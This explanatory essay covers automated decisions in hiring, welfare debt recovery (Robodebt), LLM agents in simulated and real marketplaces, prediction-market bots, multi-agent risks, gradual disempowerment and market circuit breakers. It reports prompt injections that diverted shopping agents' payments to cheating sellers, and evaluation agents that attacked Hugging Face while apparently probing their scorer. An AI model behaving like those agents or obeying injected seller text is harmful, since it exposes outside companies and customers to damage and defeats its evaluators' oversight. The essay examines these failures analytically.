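To estimate the effect on hiring, Galdin and Silbert fitted an economic model to the data from before ChatGPT, then simulated the same market without letters. In the simulation, employers hired the most capable fifth of workers 19% less often and the least capable fifth 14% more often. Work history and other visible facts were a poor substitute for letters, since they explained only about 3% of the variation in ability that letters had revealed. More capable workers also tended to charge more, so they were hired less often when employers had little besides price to compare.

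These figures are simulated and assume that letters become worthless. Employers still paid something for a higher score in 2024, so the real effect up to then was probably smaller. In the simulation, wages fell by 5%, but employers came out about even because lower wages made up for weaker hires, and the combined gains of workers and employers fell by only 1%. The jobs had budgets of $30 to $250, and a firm that interviews candidates for a permanent post has other ways to judge them. The results therefore give a good idea of who loses when letters stop being informative, but are less reliable on the size of the losses.

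### When both sides automate

When cover letters take less effort to write, employers also receive more of them. The average number of applications per job on Freelancer.com rose from 29 to 63, and an application's chance of success fell by more than half. Other causes, such as more people looking for work, may account for part of the increase.

Galdin and Silbert estimate that employers considered about 12 applications per job before ChatGPT and 17 afterwards, but the number of applications grew faster, so the share considered fell from roughly 41% to 27%. Freelancer.com's algorithm ranks applications mainly by applicants' past work on the platform rather than by what they write. Automation by applicants therefore made the platform's automated ranking more important. This puts newcomers at a disadvantage, because without a record on the platform they have little except the cover letter to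 show what they can do. Newcomers sent 21% of applications in the later period, up from 13%.

This is a mild case, because the ranking program does not read the letters and so applicants gain nothing by writing for it. If an employer uses AI to read AI-written letters, applicants have a reason to find out what the program scores highly, and the employer has a reason to keep changing it. A similar contest could develop between a hospital's billing program, which chooses the wording that earns the highest payment, and an insurer's claims-checking program, which finds new grounds to refuse it. Both sides would pay for better software and might gain little advantage, like trading firms that all buy the same faster data link. Little sound evidence yet exists on how such contests turn out or what they cost.

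### Robodebt

People in these examples could respond to a program by writing differently or charging less, but someone who receives a government debt notice has fewer options. Robodebt, a scheme the Australian government ran from 2015 to 2019, used a very simple program, with no machine learning, to demand money from people who had received welfare benefits.

Benefits in Australia depend on what a person earns in each fortnight. The tax office, however, supplied income for the whole year. National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), an investigation into six people connected with the scheme, describes the steps:

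1. The program divided a person's annual income by 26 to get an average for each fortnight.
2. It compared this average with the income the person had reported for each fortnight on benefits.
3. If the average was higher, it asked the person for evidence that he had not under-reported his income.
4. If he did not prove this, the department demanded repayment.

Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half a year, then lost her job and correctly reported no income for the other half. Her annual income of A$26,000 averages A$1,000 a fortnight, so she appeared to have hidden A$1,000 in each of the 13 fortnights she spent on benefits. If her benefit was A$500 a fortnight and fell by 50 cents for every dollar earned, the program would calculate a debt of A$6,500, the full amount she had received, when she owed nothing.

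Income averaging works only for people with steady earnings, and people who need benefits for part of a year seldom have them. Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the later inquiry, pointed out in The Conversation's *Why robodebt’s use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that averaging suits students particularly badly because the tax and academic years do not coincide.

Robodebt reversed the normal burden of proof, under which an agency that claims a debt has to show that it exists. People had to prove what they had earned as long as five years earlier, although nobody had told them at the time to keep the evidence, according to passages of the inquiry's report reproduced by Self-Employed Australia. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* describes letters that did not explain how the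 debt had arisen and, for some periods, gave no telephone number. The department treated people who gave up or never saw the letter as owing the money, which hid the program's errors and meant that a count of unchallenged debts could make the program look accurate.

The Robodebt scheme raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, or roughly A$4,300 each, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. The New Daily (2023) reported that the government wrongly recovered over A$750 million of this from 381,000 people and settled with victims for A$1.2 billion in 2020. The inquiry also heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

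### What the software did and what officials chose

The inquiry, a Royal Commission that reported in July 2023, found that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal". Averaging did not follow the method that social security law required, and its results were often wrong. Much of what the commission uncovered was about people rather than software:

- The Department of Social Services had advised that using averaging in this way was unlawful. The proposal that went to the Cabinet in March 2015 mentioned neither averaging nor the legal problem.
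- The Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, examined the scheme in 2017 and concluded that it complied with the law. The commission found that officials had withheld or misrepresented legal advice.
- The scheme continued although a tribunal had repeatedly rejected debts based on averaging. It stopped only after the government's own Solicitor-General advised in September 2019 that parts of the averaging process did not comply with the law.

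The National Anti-Corruption Commission found in 2026 that two former officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. One had intentionally misled officers of another department during work on the Cabinet proposal, and the other had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. It cleared the other four people it investigated. It did not refer the two officials for prosecution, because it lacked enough evidence admissible in a criminal court.

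The false debts came from the averaging rule, and a clerk applying it by hand would have calculated the same A$6,500. One form of the scheme was even called the PAYG Manual Intervention Process, according to Services Australia, the agency now responsible for welfare payments ("PAYG" refers to tax deducted from wages). Officials also put the burden of proof on recipients and carried on despite the warnings, and a better program could not have made those decisions for them.

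Automation mattered because it made a bad rule cheap to apply. When an employee has to examine each doubtful debt, staff time limits how many the department can pursue, and the employee has a chance to notice a mistake. An automated letter costs the department almost nothing, while the person who receives it may spend days looking for old payslips. The department's savings counted in the scheme's favour, but the recipients' time and distress did not count against it. Without automation, the same rule would probably have harmed far fewer people before someone stopped it.

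The Robodebt program followed its instructions, so in the terms used earlier it did not malfunction. The problem was partly a badly specified goal, because the officials' stated aim was to recover real overpayments and averaging could not identify them. But the department gained from false debts as long as people paid, so it had little financial reason to find the error. The harm fell on people whose main remedy was to challenge the department one case at a time.

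The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations, including a consistent legal framework for automated government decisions and a body to audit them. It also recommended that departments tell people when they use automated decision-making, explain it in plain language and let independent experts examine the rules. Australia still had no binding framework in November 2026, according to Tin Tức's *Lo ngại rủi ro khi AI tham gia quyết định hành chính* (2026), a Vietnamese report on a warning by the Centre for Public Integrity, an Australian research group. In September, independent member of parliament Kate Chaney had introduced a bill that would require agencies to notify people of automated decisions and explain them.

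The centre's main current example is a program that determines how much home care older Australians receive. It often underestimates what they need, and the trained staff who assess each person are not allowed to correct the result, even when it is plainly wrong.

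## AI agents that buy, sell and negotiate for people

Companies now offer LLM agents that can do many jobs for anyone who asks, whereas Robodebt's program did one job for one government department. A person describes what they want in a sentence or two, and the agent searches, compares, negotiates and pays. In *Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Finance*, Aldridge, An and colleagues (2026) distinguish such systems from ordinary trading algorithms by their ability to set intermediate goals and change strategy without new instructions.

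Findings about specialised algorithms may not apply to agents built on large language models (LLMs). Unlike a Q-learning agent, an LLM agent enters a market with tendencies from its earlier training, and every copy of the model may share them. It also reads what the other side writes, so a seller can try to persuade it to make a bad purchase. Gong (2026), in *AI Agents in Financial Markets*, argues that the effect on markets depends less on how intelligent the models are than on how firms distribute, connect and govern them. The paper is mainly conceptual, so evidence for this claim has to come from other work.

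### A market with agents on both sides

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a study mostly by Microsoft researchers, simulated a market in which some agents shopped for customers and others sold for businesses. A customer might want empanadas from a restaurant with free parking. His agent would search a directory, ask restaurants about prices and parking, which the directory did not list, and pay for one of the priced offers it received. The researchers also built a version with contractors instead of Mexican restaurants. All the customers and businesses were invented, and the larger market had 100 customers and 300 businesses.

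A purchase was worth twice the average price of the items if it met every requirement, and nothing otherwise. If the average price was $20 and the agent paid $18, the customer gained $40 − $18 = $22. If the purchase missed a requirement, for example because the restaurant had no parking, the customer lost the whole $18.

The models included OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, and several smaller open models. When the directory supplied the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini came very close to the best possible result. With an ordinary keyword search, the leading models still did better than a shopper who knew every menu and price but nothing about parking, which suggests that asking questions helped.

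The agents accepted the first offer they received 60–100% of the time, depending on the model and the market, and rarely accepted the third. Bansal and colleagues describe this as a 10- to 30-fold advantage for responding first, but the smallest advantage was well below that. GPT-4.1 accepted a contractor's offer 60% of the time if it came first and 13.3% if it came third, a ratio of 4.5. The order of search results had much less effect, at least on the leading models.

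An agent that accepts the first offer it receives does its customer no harm if the offers are equally good, but it can overpay if they differ. If three restaurants offer the same meal for $20, $18 and $15, in that order, the agent overpays by $5. Restaurants would then gain many orders by paying for a faster server and none by cutting their prices. This would give businesses a reason to compete on speed, as trading firms do, although here the cause is how customers' agents choose rather than an exchange's rules. A platform might weaken that incentive by holding all offers for a minute and delivering them together, as in a batch auction. This could work, since the leading models chose fairly evenly from a list, but it would need testing.

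When the directory returned 100 results instead of three, total customer welfare in the larger restaurant market fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 and 65.4% with Sonnet 4. The researchers ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, so its figure may not reflect what the model can do. Most models contacted only a few businesses however many they saw. Gemini contacted all of them, but that did not improve its results. Bansal and colleagues suspect that a longer list leads agents to start more conversations with unsuitable businesses, some of which then send the first offer.

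The researchers also let some businesses cheat in their descriptions, using fake awards, invented reviews, scare stories about rivals, and two strengths of prompt injection, which is text written to look like an instruction to the model. The stronger injection claimed that the health authorities had closed a competitor. The five tactics had almost no effect on Sonnet 4.5, and the stronger injection had some effect on Gemini. With GPT-4o and two of the small open models, injections often diverted every payment to the cheating business. A model that resists these five texts may still be manipulated by one that a seller has refined over thousands of attempts.

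Bansal and colleagues point out that customers lost money here because their agents made mistakes, not because the agents served someone else. Newer models have replaced the ones tested and may make fewer of these mistakes. The simulated market was also static, whereas real sellers would learn which openings work, and real customers might drop an agent that kept overpaying if they noticed.

### Selling the office's spare snowboard

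A trial with real belongings suggests that they might not notice. In December 2025 Anthropic's model, Claude, interviewed 69 of the company's employees about what they would like to sell and buy. Each employee then got an agent with $100 to spend. The agents posted listings and haggled on the company's chat system, and no one could intervene. According to Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), the agents agreed 186 deals worth just over $4,000, including one for the same snowboard the buyer already owned. The employees then handed over the goods.

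Anthropic ran four copies of this market at once. In two of them, including the one whose deals people carried out, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each person's agent had an even chance of using the smaller Haiku 4.5 instead. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. These differences are large relative to the median price of $12. Opus users also completed about two more deals each. Instructions to bargain aggressively made no statistically significant difference.

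If both the buyer and the seller switch from Haiku to Opus, the two price effects nearly cancel, and the price rises by only about 23 cents. So most of the price advantage comes from having a better agent than the other side, and people could end up paying for better agents just to keep up, as the trading firms did with their data links. The extra deals may be a real benefit, unless Opus agents took them from Haiku agents.

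Employees rated the fairness of deals by the two models almost identically, at 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku, where 4 was perfectly fair. Twenty-eight people had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other. Seventeen preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, but chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about a third of the time. The participants were a small group of volunteers from one company, judging deals involving a few dollars that nobody carried out. Anthropic sells both models and has an interest in showing that the stronger one is worth having. Still, the finding weakens the common argument that competition between agents will correct their faults, because customers who cannot tell that their agent gets bad prices have no reason to replace it.

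### Automated accounts on prediction markets

Automated accounts already trade extensively with strangers on Polymarket, a website where people bet on elections, sport and other events. Users buy shares in an outcome, and each share pays $1 if that outcome happens and nothing otherwise. A public ledger records every trade but not who owns each account, or wallet, so analysts have to infer from a wallet's trades whether a program runs it.

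Two recent counts of bots on Polymarket use different rules. In April 2026, Silverman, Popper and Patino applied a rule devised by Joshua Della Vedova, a finance professor, to Polymarket's records in *Most prediction market traders are losing money while bots rack up gains*. Bitquery, a company that sells blockchain data, applied a stricter test in *How much of Polymarket is bots?* (2026). The shares of wallets and volume from the first analysis come from PYMNTS's summary, *Most Polymarket Users Lose Money as Top Accounts Win Big*.

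| | Silverman and colleagues | Bitquery |
|---|---|---|
| Period | From the start of 2025 to April 2026 | September 2025 to August 2026 |
| What counts as automated | At least 50 trades per active day on average, or 1,000 in all | Orders in all 24 hours of at least one day, typically less than a minute apart |
| Share of wallets | 5% | 0.5% |
| Share of trading | 75% of volume | 63% of trades, 28% of the money |
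| Combined result | Gain of $131 million | Loss of $0.5 million before fees and $2.8 million after them, over nine days in August 2026 |

The first rule probably counts some busy people as programs, and the second misses programs that pause or act slowly. Neither can detect a language model. CNA's *I built an AI trading platform in six days. That's terrifying* repeats a third-hand claim that AI agents run more than 30% of Polymarket wallets, but even the looser rule finds only 5%. The commentary is more useful for showing who can now build such a system. Its author, a hydrologist who had never traded, built one in under a week with an AI coding tool. A survey of regulated firms would not count that program.

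Figures for shares of trading volume also need caution. Bloomberg's *Polymarket Volume Inflated by ‘Artificial’ Activity, Study Finds* (2025) reports that Columbia University researchers estimated that wash trading, in which people rapidly buy and sell the same contracts to fake activity, made up an average of 25% of Polymarket's volume over three years. The study had not yet been peer reviewed. Fortune (2025) reports the researchers' estimates as 45% for sports and 17% for elections.

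Della Vedova found that ordinary traders picked the right answer more often than the bots but bought late, at bad prices. Someone who buys shares at 92 cents and is right 90% of the time loses 2 cents a share on average. A program that buys at 55 cents and is right only 60% of the time gains 5 cents. Quantpedia's *Who Profits from Prediction Markets?* reports that bots typically bought more than eight days before a bet was settled and casual traders about three, and that this timing explains roughly 70% of the bots' advantage. Most of the rest came from better execution, including earning the spread instead of paying it. *Who Wins and Who Loses in Prediction Markets?*, by Akey, Grégoire and colleagues, did not separate bots from people, but it also found that successful traders supply liquidity, and that the top 1% of profitable users took 76.5% of the profits.

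Bitquery's nine-day analysis in August doesn't contradict this, because it includes only bets that opened and closed within those nine days, which leaves almost no room for an eight-day head start. Most of the automated accounts in the longer analysis also lost money, and 823 big winners earned most of the $131 million. Both analyses therefore fit a familiar pattern in which a few fast, patient traders profit from slower ones. That pattern does not require language models, and what LLM agents do on Polymarket remains unknown.

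### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), Lewis Hammond, Alan Chan and colleagues describe three ways that interactions between advanced agents can go wrong, classified by what the agents are trying to achieve.

Miscoordination occurs when agents have the same goal but fail to work together. Two driverless cars that meet head-on in a narrow street will collide if one has learned to swerve to its left and the other to its right. Conflict occurs when agents have different goals and miss a settlement that would suit both. A buyer's agent that would pay up to $70 for a bicycle and a seller's agent that would accept $50 can both hold out for a better price until the deal collapses. Collusion occurs when agents cooperate at someone else's expense, as LLM sellers did when they kept prices high.

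Agents that can talk, make binding promises and check one another's reputations should avoid many crashes and failed deals, but the same abilities would help a group of sellers sustain a cartel. A developer who measures only how well agents cooperate could therefore make collusion more likely without detecting it in tests.

Hammond and colleagues list seven risk factors behind these failures. The examples in the table are simple illustrations.

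| Risk factor | How it could cause harm among agents that trade |
|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | A seller's agent hides a defect, so buyers' agents distrust honest sellers too |
| Network effects | Agents pass on a report, each keeping 95% of the facts, and only two thirds survive eight handovers |
| Selection pressures | Customers keep the agents that win the best prices, including those that win by lying |
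| Destabilising dynamics | Agents react to one another's prices in a loop, as the two booksellers' programs did |
| Commitment and trust | Two agents could both gain from a deal, but neither can prove that it will deliver |
| Emergent agency | A group of agents pursues something that no member would or could pursue alone |
| Multi-agent security | A malicious message takes over one agent, which passes it on to the agents it deals with |

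The first five are long-standing problems among people and firms. Emergent agency is the hardest to identify, because an observer can describe almost any group as if it had a purpose. A classification like this gives no probabilities, so it is more useful as a list of things to test than as a forecast.

### An evaluation that harmed an outside company

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity evaluation cooperated in an attack on the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and had no part in the test. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated and judged in August that the agents seemed to be mainly trying to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked.

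If METR is right, this is a serious example of an agent pursuing a score that doesn't count damage to others. The agents' cooperation also shows that LLM agents can coordinate harmfully outside a simulated market. But OpenAI did not want this result, so the case is closer to a badly specified goal and a failure to contain the agents than to a side effect that profits the owner. The agents were also taking a test of hacking skills, which makes an attack far more likely than it would be for an agent buying lunch. Any judgement about the agents' motive is also less certain than the record of what they did.

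### Could institutions drift away from people?

A stronger claim is that the whole economy could stop serving people even if every AI system did what its owner asked. Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, described how this could happen in a 2021 essay, *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like*. In his story, companies automate their management one after another, and the automated companies trade mostly with each other, faster than people can follow. A company that slows down to consult people loses business. Production keeps growing until it uses up resources people need to survive, such as drinkable water.

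Critch calls this a "robust agent-agnostic process", meaning it leads to the same outcome whoever fills the roles in it. If one company pulls out, a competitor takes over its customers, so the problem can't be traced to one faulty program.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, argues that institutions serve people because they depend on them. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and cultures need people to carry them on. This gives people influence beyond their formal rights, because they can strike, move away or refuse to cooperate. If AI can do the work more cheaply, institutions need people less, and that influence weakens even if people keep all their formal rights. The losses can also reinforce one another. A government that raises most of its revenue from automated companies has more reason to listen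 to them than to its citizens, and the companies can use their wealth to shape both laws and public opinion. None of this requires a hostile AI, and each step may look like an improvement to whoever takes it.

One reply is that owners would keep control. In the discussion of Critch's essay, Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, argued that such a story still seems to need alignment to fail somewhere. If people had AI advisers that really worked for them, they could ask where the economy was heading and act before it got there. This is a good answer to the part of the story in which everyone, including shareholders, fails to see disaster coming. It is less reassuring for people who own very little, and it assumes that owners can tell when things are going badly, which Anthropic's employees mostly could not. Knowing is also not always enough, since every driver in Braess's network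 could understand the problem and still take the shortcut unless the drivers had a way to hold one another to an agreement not to.

Competition also rewards companies that serve people, as long as people have money to spend. Christiano added that looking after people would cost very little compared with what such an economy could produce. Critch agreed about the long run but expected companies that ignored human values to get ahead at first. Their disagreement is about how much serving people slows a company's growth. Suppose two companies start at the same size. One reinvests everything and grows by 10% a year, while the other spends some of its income on people and grows by 9%. After 50 years the first is about 1.6 times as large as the second. If serving people reduces the second company's growth to zero, the first ends up about 117 times as large.

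Paying people dividends or taxes is probably a cost of the first kind. Waiting for people to understand and approve each decision could be closer to the second, at least where rivals act in seconds. People might therefore stay rich while losing their say in decisions. Whether that counts as a disaster depends on how much one values self-government for its own sake.

Critics also find the supporting analogies loose. The usual comparison is to governments that live on oil revenue, some of which pay little attention to their citizens. But Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil and has remained one. Pensioners do little paid work, yet they keep their influence through votes and savings. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that pensioners live among workers who expect to grow old themselves, and that no country has yet had to keep its institutions responsive when hardly anyone's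 work was needed. That is true, but it also means that their own claim can't be tested directly against history.

The comparison with financial markets is even looser, because the Flash Crash was over within an hour, while the disempowerment argument is about changes over decades. Voters, courts and owners would have time to react, but the changes would be so gradual that they would have no reason to do so on any single day.

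## Circuit breakers, kill switches and duties on firms

When a market is crashing, people may have only minutes to respond, far less time than voters and courts have to respond to a change that takes decades. Many of the rules that protect markets from automated agents are therefore automatic too. A rule can change how the market works, limit what an agent may do, alter the agent's objective, or influence which agents are in the market.

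| What the measure changes | Examples | What it can interrupt | What it leaves alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| The market's rules | Trading halts, price bands, batch auctions | Selling that feeds on itself; with batch auctions, the race for speed | Learned restraint between sellers; the shared error that starts a fall |
| The agent's permitted actions | Limits on orders and positions, kill switches | A malfunctioning program; one firm's part in a selling loop | Loops in which every firm stays within its limits; learned restraint |
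| The agent's objective | A charge for harm to others | Any side effect that someone can measure and price | Effects that nobody can measure; people adapting to a score |
| The mix of agents | Limits on reliance on one model or supplier | Errors that come from a shared model | Errors that come from shared news; the race for speed |

Trading halts and order limits have been in force for years. Rules on agents' objectives or on the mix of agents barely exist.

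### How trading halts work

A circuit breaker halts trading when prices move too far too fast. American exchanges introduced them after the presidential task force on the 1987 crash recommended them. The current market-wide version compares the S&P 500 with its previous close.

| Fall in the S&P 500 | Effect on all American share trading |
|---|---|
| 7% | 15-minute halt, unless it is 3:25 p.m. or later |
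| 13% | Another 15-minute halt, with the same exception |
| 20% | The market closes for the day |

Separate price bands apply to each share. If a large company's shares have traded at an average of $20 over the past five minutes, the band is usually 5% either way, so nobody can trade them below $19 or above $21. If the best offer to sell drops to $19 and no one accepts it within 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes on every exchange. These bands, introduced in 2013, would have prevented Accenture's shares from trading at one cent, as they did in May 2010.

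In the formula for self-feeding sales, a halt is meant to reduce λ, the fall in price per unit sold, by giving buyers time to arrive and check for bad news. It does not reduce *q*, the amount that the rules sell for each 1% fall. For example, an investor whose lender demands more margin still has to sell when trading resumes. The five-second pause in 2010 seems to have worked, as prices rose even though the large sell program continued. A much longer halt failed on the Tuesday of the 1987 crash, when portfolio insurers resumed selling afterwards and prices fell again.

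### China's four-day experiment

China adopted a stricter design in January 2016. A move of 5% in the CSI 300, an index of large companies listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen, halted trading for 15 minutes, and a move of 7% closed the market for the day. On 4 January, the first trading day under the rule, the index had fallen 5% by early afternoon, and it reached 7% about seven minutes after trading resumed. On 7 January it fell 5% within 15 minutes of opening and reached 7% about two minutes after trading resumed. Regulators suspended the rule that evening, after four trading days.

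The two thresholds were too close together, with a gap of two percentage points compared with six between the first two American thresholds. Once trading resumed, anyone who wanted to sell that day knew that a fall to the second threshold would lock him in until the next morning. Suppose being locked in would cost an investor 4%, while selling in a hurry costs 0.5%. He can expect to gain by selling at once if he thinks the chance of a closure is above one in eight. Each such sale makes closure more likely, which gives the next investor a stronger reason to sell, as in a bank run.

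But the breaker was probably not the main cause of the fall. Investors were already worried about weak manufacturing figures, a falling currency and the approaching end of a ban on sales by large shareholders. Shanghai's main index also fell by more than 5% on 11 January and by more than 6% on 26 January, when no market-wide breaker was in force. The speed of the last two percentage points of the fall is better evidence against the design than the size of the month's losses.

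### Do traders rush to sell before a halt?

Economists call this rush the magnet effect. Avanidhar Subrahmanyam showed in 1994 that traders who fear a halt may trade earlier, which makes prices more volatile and the halt more likely. Hui Chen, Anton Petukhov and colleagues (2024) found a similar effect in a model where the more optimistic investors borrow to buy shares. As a halt approaches, these investors have to reduce their borrowing because they cannot adjust their positions while the market is closed. Pessimists then set the price, so it falls faster near the threshold.

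Field evidence is mixed on the magnet effect, in which prices speed up as they approach a limit. On the Taiwan Stock Exchange, David Cho, Jeffrey Russell and colleagues (2003) found this effect near the upper daily limit, but only weak evidence of it near the lower one. David Abad and Roberto Pascual (2007) found no magnet effect in Spain, where a share that reaches its limit goes into an auction lasting about five minutes. This difference would make sense if traders mainly fear being locked in for long, though the two markets differ in many other ways.

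The S&P 500 triggered the 7% halt on four days in March 2020 and never reached the next threshold, 13%. A working group of exchanges and other market firms concluded in 2021 that the halts had helped to calm the market, and found no significant magnet effect. But the exchanges were assessing their own rule, and on three of those days the index fell 7% within six minutes of the opening, which left hardly any time to observe a rush to sell before the halt.

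Halts can cause problems even when nobody rushes to trade before they begin. They stop people who need cash from selling, and they stop traders who have bought in one market from hedging in another. On 24 August 2015, price bands triggered 1,278 five-minute pauses in 471 American shares and exchange-traded funds. Arbitrageurs could not safely keep the funds' prices in line with those of the shares the funds held, and some funds fell much further than their shares. Although each pause made sense alone, together they made it harder for the rest of the market to find buyers.

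### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

A trading halt comes after prices have moved, but limits inside a trading firm can stop bad orders before they reach the market. The failure of Knight Capital, then one of the largest American share-trading firms, is the standard example of what happens without such limits. The SEC described the failure in an October 2013 order.

Knight was updating the program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. A technician copied the new code to seven of the program's eight servers but missed one, and no one checked his work. That server still contained Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused the signal that had once switched Power Peg on.

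When the market opened on 1 August 2012, the eighth server received this signal and started Power Peg. The function was supposed to send small orders until it had filled the customer's order. But in 2005 Knight had moved the code that counted completed trades and had not retested Power Peg, so the function kept sending orders. In about 45 minutes, Knight's system turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up owning about $3.5 billion of some stocks and owing about $3.15 billion of others, and it lost over $460 million.

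Knight's staff had several chances to prevent or limit the loss. Before the market opened, an internal system sent them 97 emails that mentioned an error with Power Peg, but Knight had not designed the emails as alerts and nobody acted on them. During the episode, employees removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which made the problem worse because those servers then started running Power Peg too.

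According to the SEC's order, Knight had no control that compared the orders leaving the program with those entering it. The unwanted trades went into an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not linked that limit to anything that could block an order. It also did not automatically check new orders against the firm's total capital. Staff had to watch positions on a screen that did not automatically warn them when positions exceeded a limit. The SEC fined Knight $12 million, and a rival, Getco, merged with it in 2013.

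Knight bore most of the loss from this malfunction and so had a strong incentive to prevent it. A limit that blocked the orders would have served both Knight and the market. Price movements alone would have been a poor way to detect the problem. The SEC found that Knight's trades helped to move the prices of 75 of the 154 shares by more than 5%, so about half did not move that much.

### What firms must do by law

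Knight broke the SEC's market access rule, which was adopted in November 2010 and had applied to brokers for about a year. A broker with direct access to an exchange must have automatic controls that block any order that would take a customer, or the broker itself, over a preset credit or capital limit. The controls must also reject orders that have an obviously wrong price or size or appear to be duplicates. The broker must control these checks itself, so it can no longer let some customers send orders to exchanges unfiltered. Its chief executive must certify each year that the controls comply with the rule.

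The European Union's rules, in force since January 2018, cover more stages of a program's use. A firm must test a trading algorithm away from the live market, partly to check whether it could contribute to disorderly trading, and then introduce it with limits on how much it can trade. At least once a year, the firm must check whether its systems can handle twice the highest volume of messages and trades of the previous six months. Staff must monitor trading in real time, with alerts within five seconds. Every firm must also have a kill function that can immediately cancel all its unfilled orders on every exchange. The exchanges must have their own kill functions and circuit breakers.

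A kill function cancels orders but does not undo trades. If Knight had stopped its program after ten minutes, it would still have had to close the positions it had built up by then. Stopping a program can also hurt others. Cancelling the orders of a program that is selling into a falling market relieves the pressure on prices, but cancelling a market maker's bids removes buyers when they are most needed.

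### Loops across firms

Both sets of rules apply to one firm at a time, but a selling loop can run through many firms that all stay within their limits. Suppose 20 firms run identical selling programs, each with a λ*q* of 0.045. A firm that tests its program in a simulated market where no one else reacts will see a 2% shock grow to 2/(1 − 0.045), or about 2.1%. With all 20 programs running, λ*q* is 0.9 and the same shock grows to 20%.

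No program has malfunctioned, and a manager who looks at his own orders sees a modest sale after a fall in prices. If one firm halved its selling, the total fall would shrink from 20% to about 16%. The other 19 firms would get most of the benefit, while the cautious firm would hold more of the falling shares. Someone would need to know what all 20 programs do to detect the danger in advance, and competitors will not share that information with one another.

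A central bank is better placed to ask how firms' responses would combine. The Bank of England has already run an exercise in which about 50 financial firms described how they would respond to a shock, then responded again after learning how the others' actions would affect the market. Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, said in a speech at the European Central Bank's annual forum in Sintra that AI makes such exercises more important (*Agents of change*, 2026). She said that the question is no longer only whether firms can use models well, but also whether the system can "observe and contain their resulting behaviours".

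### Changing the objective

Breeden also asked whether agents' objectives could include public policy goals. Such goals would work like the tolls in Braess's road network, which make drivers take into account the delay they cause others.

Suppose a program sells *x* thousand contracts a minute. Waiting costs its owner 4/*x* dollars per contract, because the price may fall before the program sells. The program's own sales also push the price down, which costs the owner *x* dollars per contract. The total cost is lowest at *x* = 2, where it is $4 per contract. Now suppose the same sales also force other investors to sell and cost them 3*x* dollars per contract. A program that counts this harm minimises 4/*x* + 4*x*, so it sells at half the speed, *x* = 1.

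| Objective | Contracts per minute | Owner's cost per contract | Others' cost per contract | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner's cost only | 2,000 | $4 | $6 | $10 |
| Everyone's cost | 1,000 | $5 | $3 | $8 |

The better objective saves $2 a contract overall but costs the owner $1, so he will not choose it unless a rule or a charge makes him. The regulator would also have to know the number set at 3 in this formula, which may be close to zero on a quiet day and very large when bids are running out. If the program relies on a proxy for that number, such as trading volume, the proxy can fail when bids are running out, as it did in 2010.

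### Requiring different models

A regulator could instead try to reduce shared errors by making firms use different models. Suppose the best model's error has a variance of 1, and a second model makes unrelated errors with a variance of 4. If half the market uses each, the variance of the average error is (1 + 4)/4, or 1.25, which is worse than if everyone used the best model. If only a fifth of the market uses the second model, the variance is 0.8² × 1 + 0.2² × 4 = 0.8, which is better. A small group of traders using a less accurate but independent model can therefore improve prices for everyone. But each of them does worse with that model, so a rule requiring variety would have to decide which firms take the loss.

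A regulator also cannot assume that models from different suppliers are independent, because they can make almost identical mistakes, as models from Google and Writer did. Britain already supervises some suppliers on which many financial firms depend, under its critical third parties regime. According to Legal 500's *Chancellor Sets Out Recommendations For The Financial Policy Committee* (2026), the Treasury asked the committee in a letter of 28 October 2026 to monitor this regime, including the risk of relying on too few suppliers. The regime mainly aims to keep services running, so a model that is always available but gives every bank the same bad advice might not breach its requirements.

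### Regulators' positions in late 2026

British regulators see trading by AI agents mainly as a risk to prepare for. In October 2025 Jonathan Hall of the Financial Policy Committee told members of parliament that the Bank of England saw no systemic risk from AI in markets at the time, as Les Commons reported in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*. In November 2026 he warned that trading agents could collude and threaten liquidity. The committee still considers agents' use in the most important financial functions to be limited, according to Business Quarter, but wants safeguards to grow as firms give agents more authority. It also recognises that harm could arise even if every agent pursues its intended objective.

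The summary of the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, refers to recent incidents that showed how hard it is to control both single agents and groups of them. It links these incidents to cyber and operational risks. The forced selling it describes came from hedge funds with a lot of borrowed money, a more familiar source than agents. Their selling seems to have contributed to a rise in French government bond yields.

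Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, gave his fourth speech in a year on AI on 16 November, *Some potential financial stability implications of artificial intelligence* (Barr, 2026). CNA reports that he warned of herding, of self-learning algorithms that manipulate markets, and of customers' agents that could speed up a bank run by moving deposits quickly. *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports his concern that traders may rely on a small group of models trained on overlapping data. In a Federal Reserve survey published three days earlier, 87% of contacts named AI as a salient risk to the financial system. The figure is weak evidence of concern about trading agents, because it also covers cyberattacks, complex borrowing by AI companies and possible disappointing profits at those companies.

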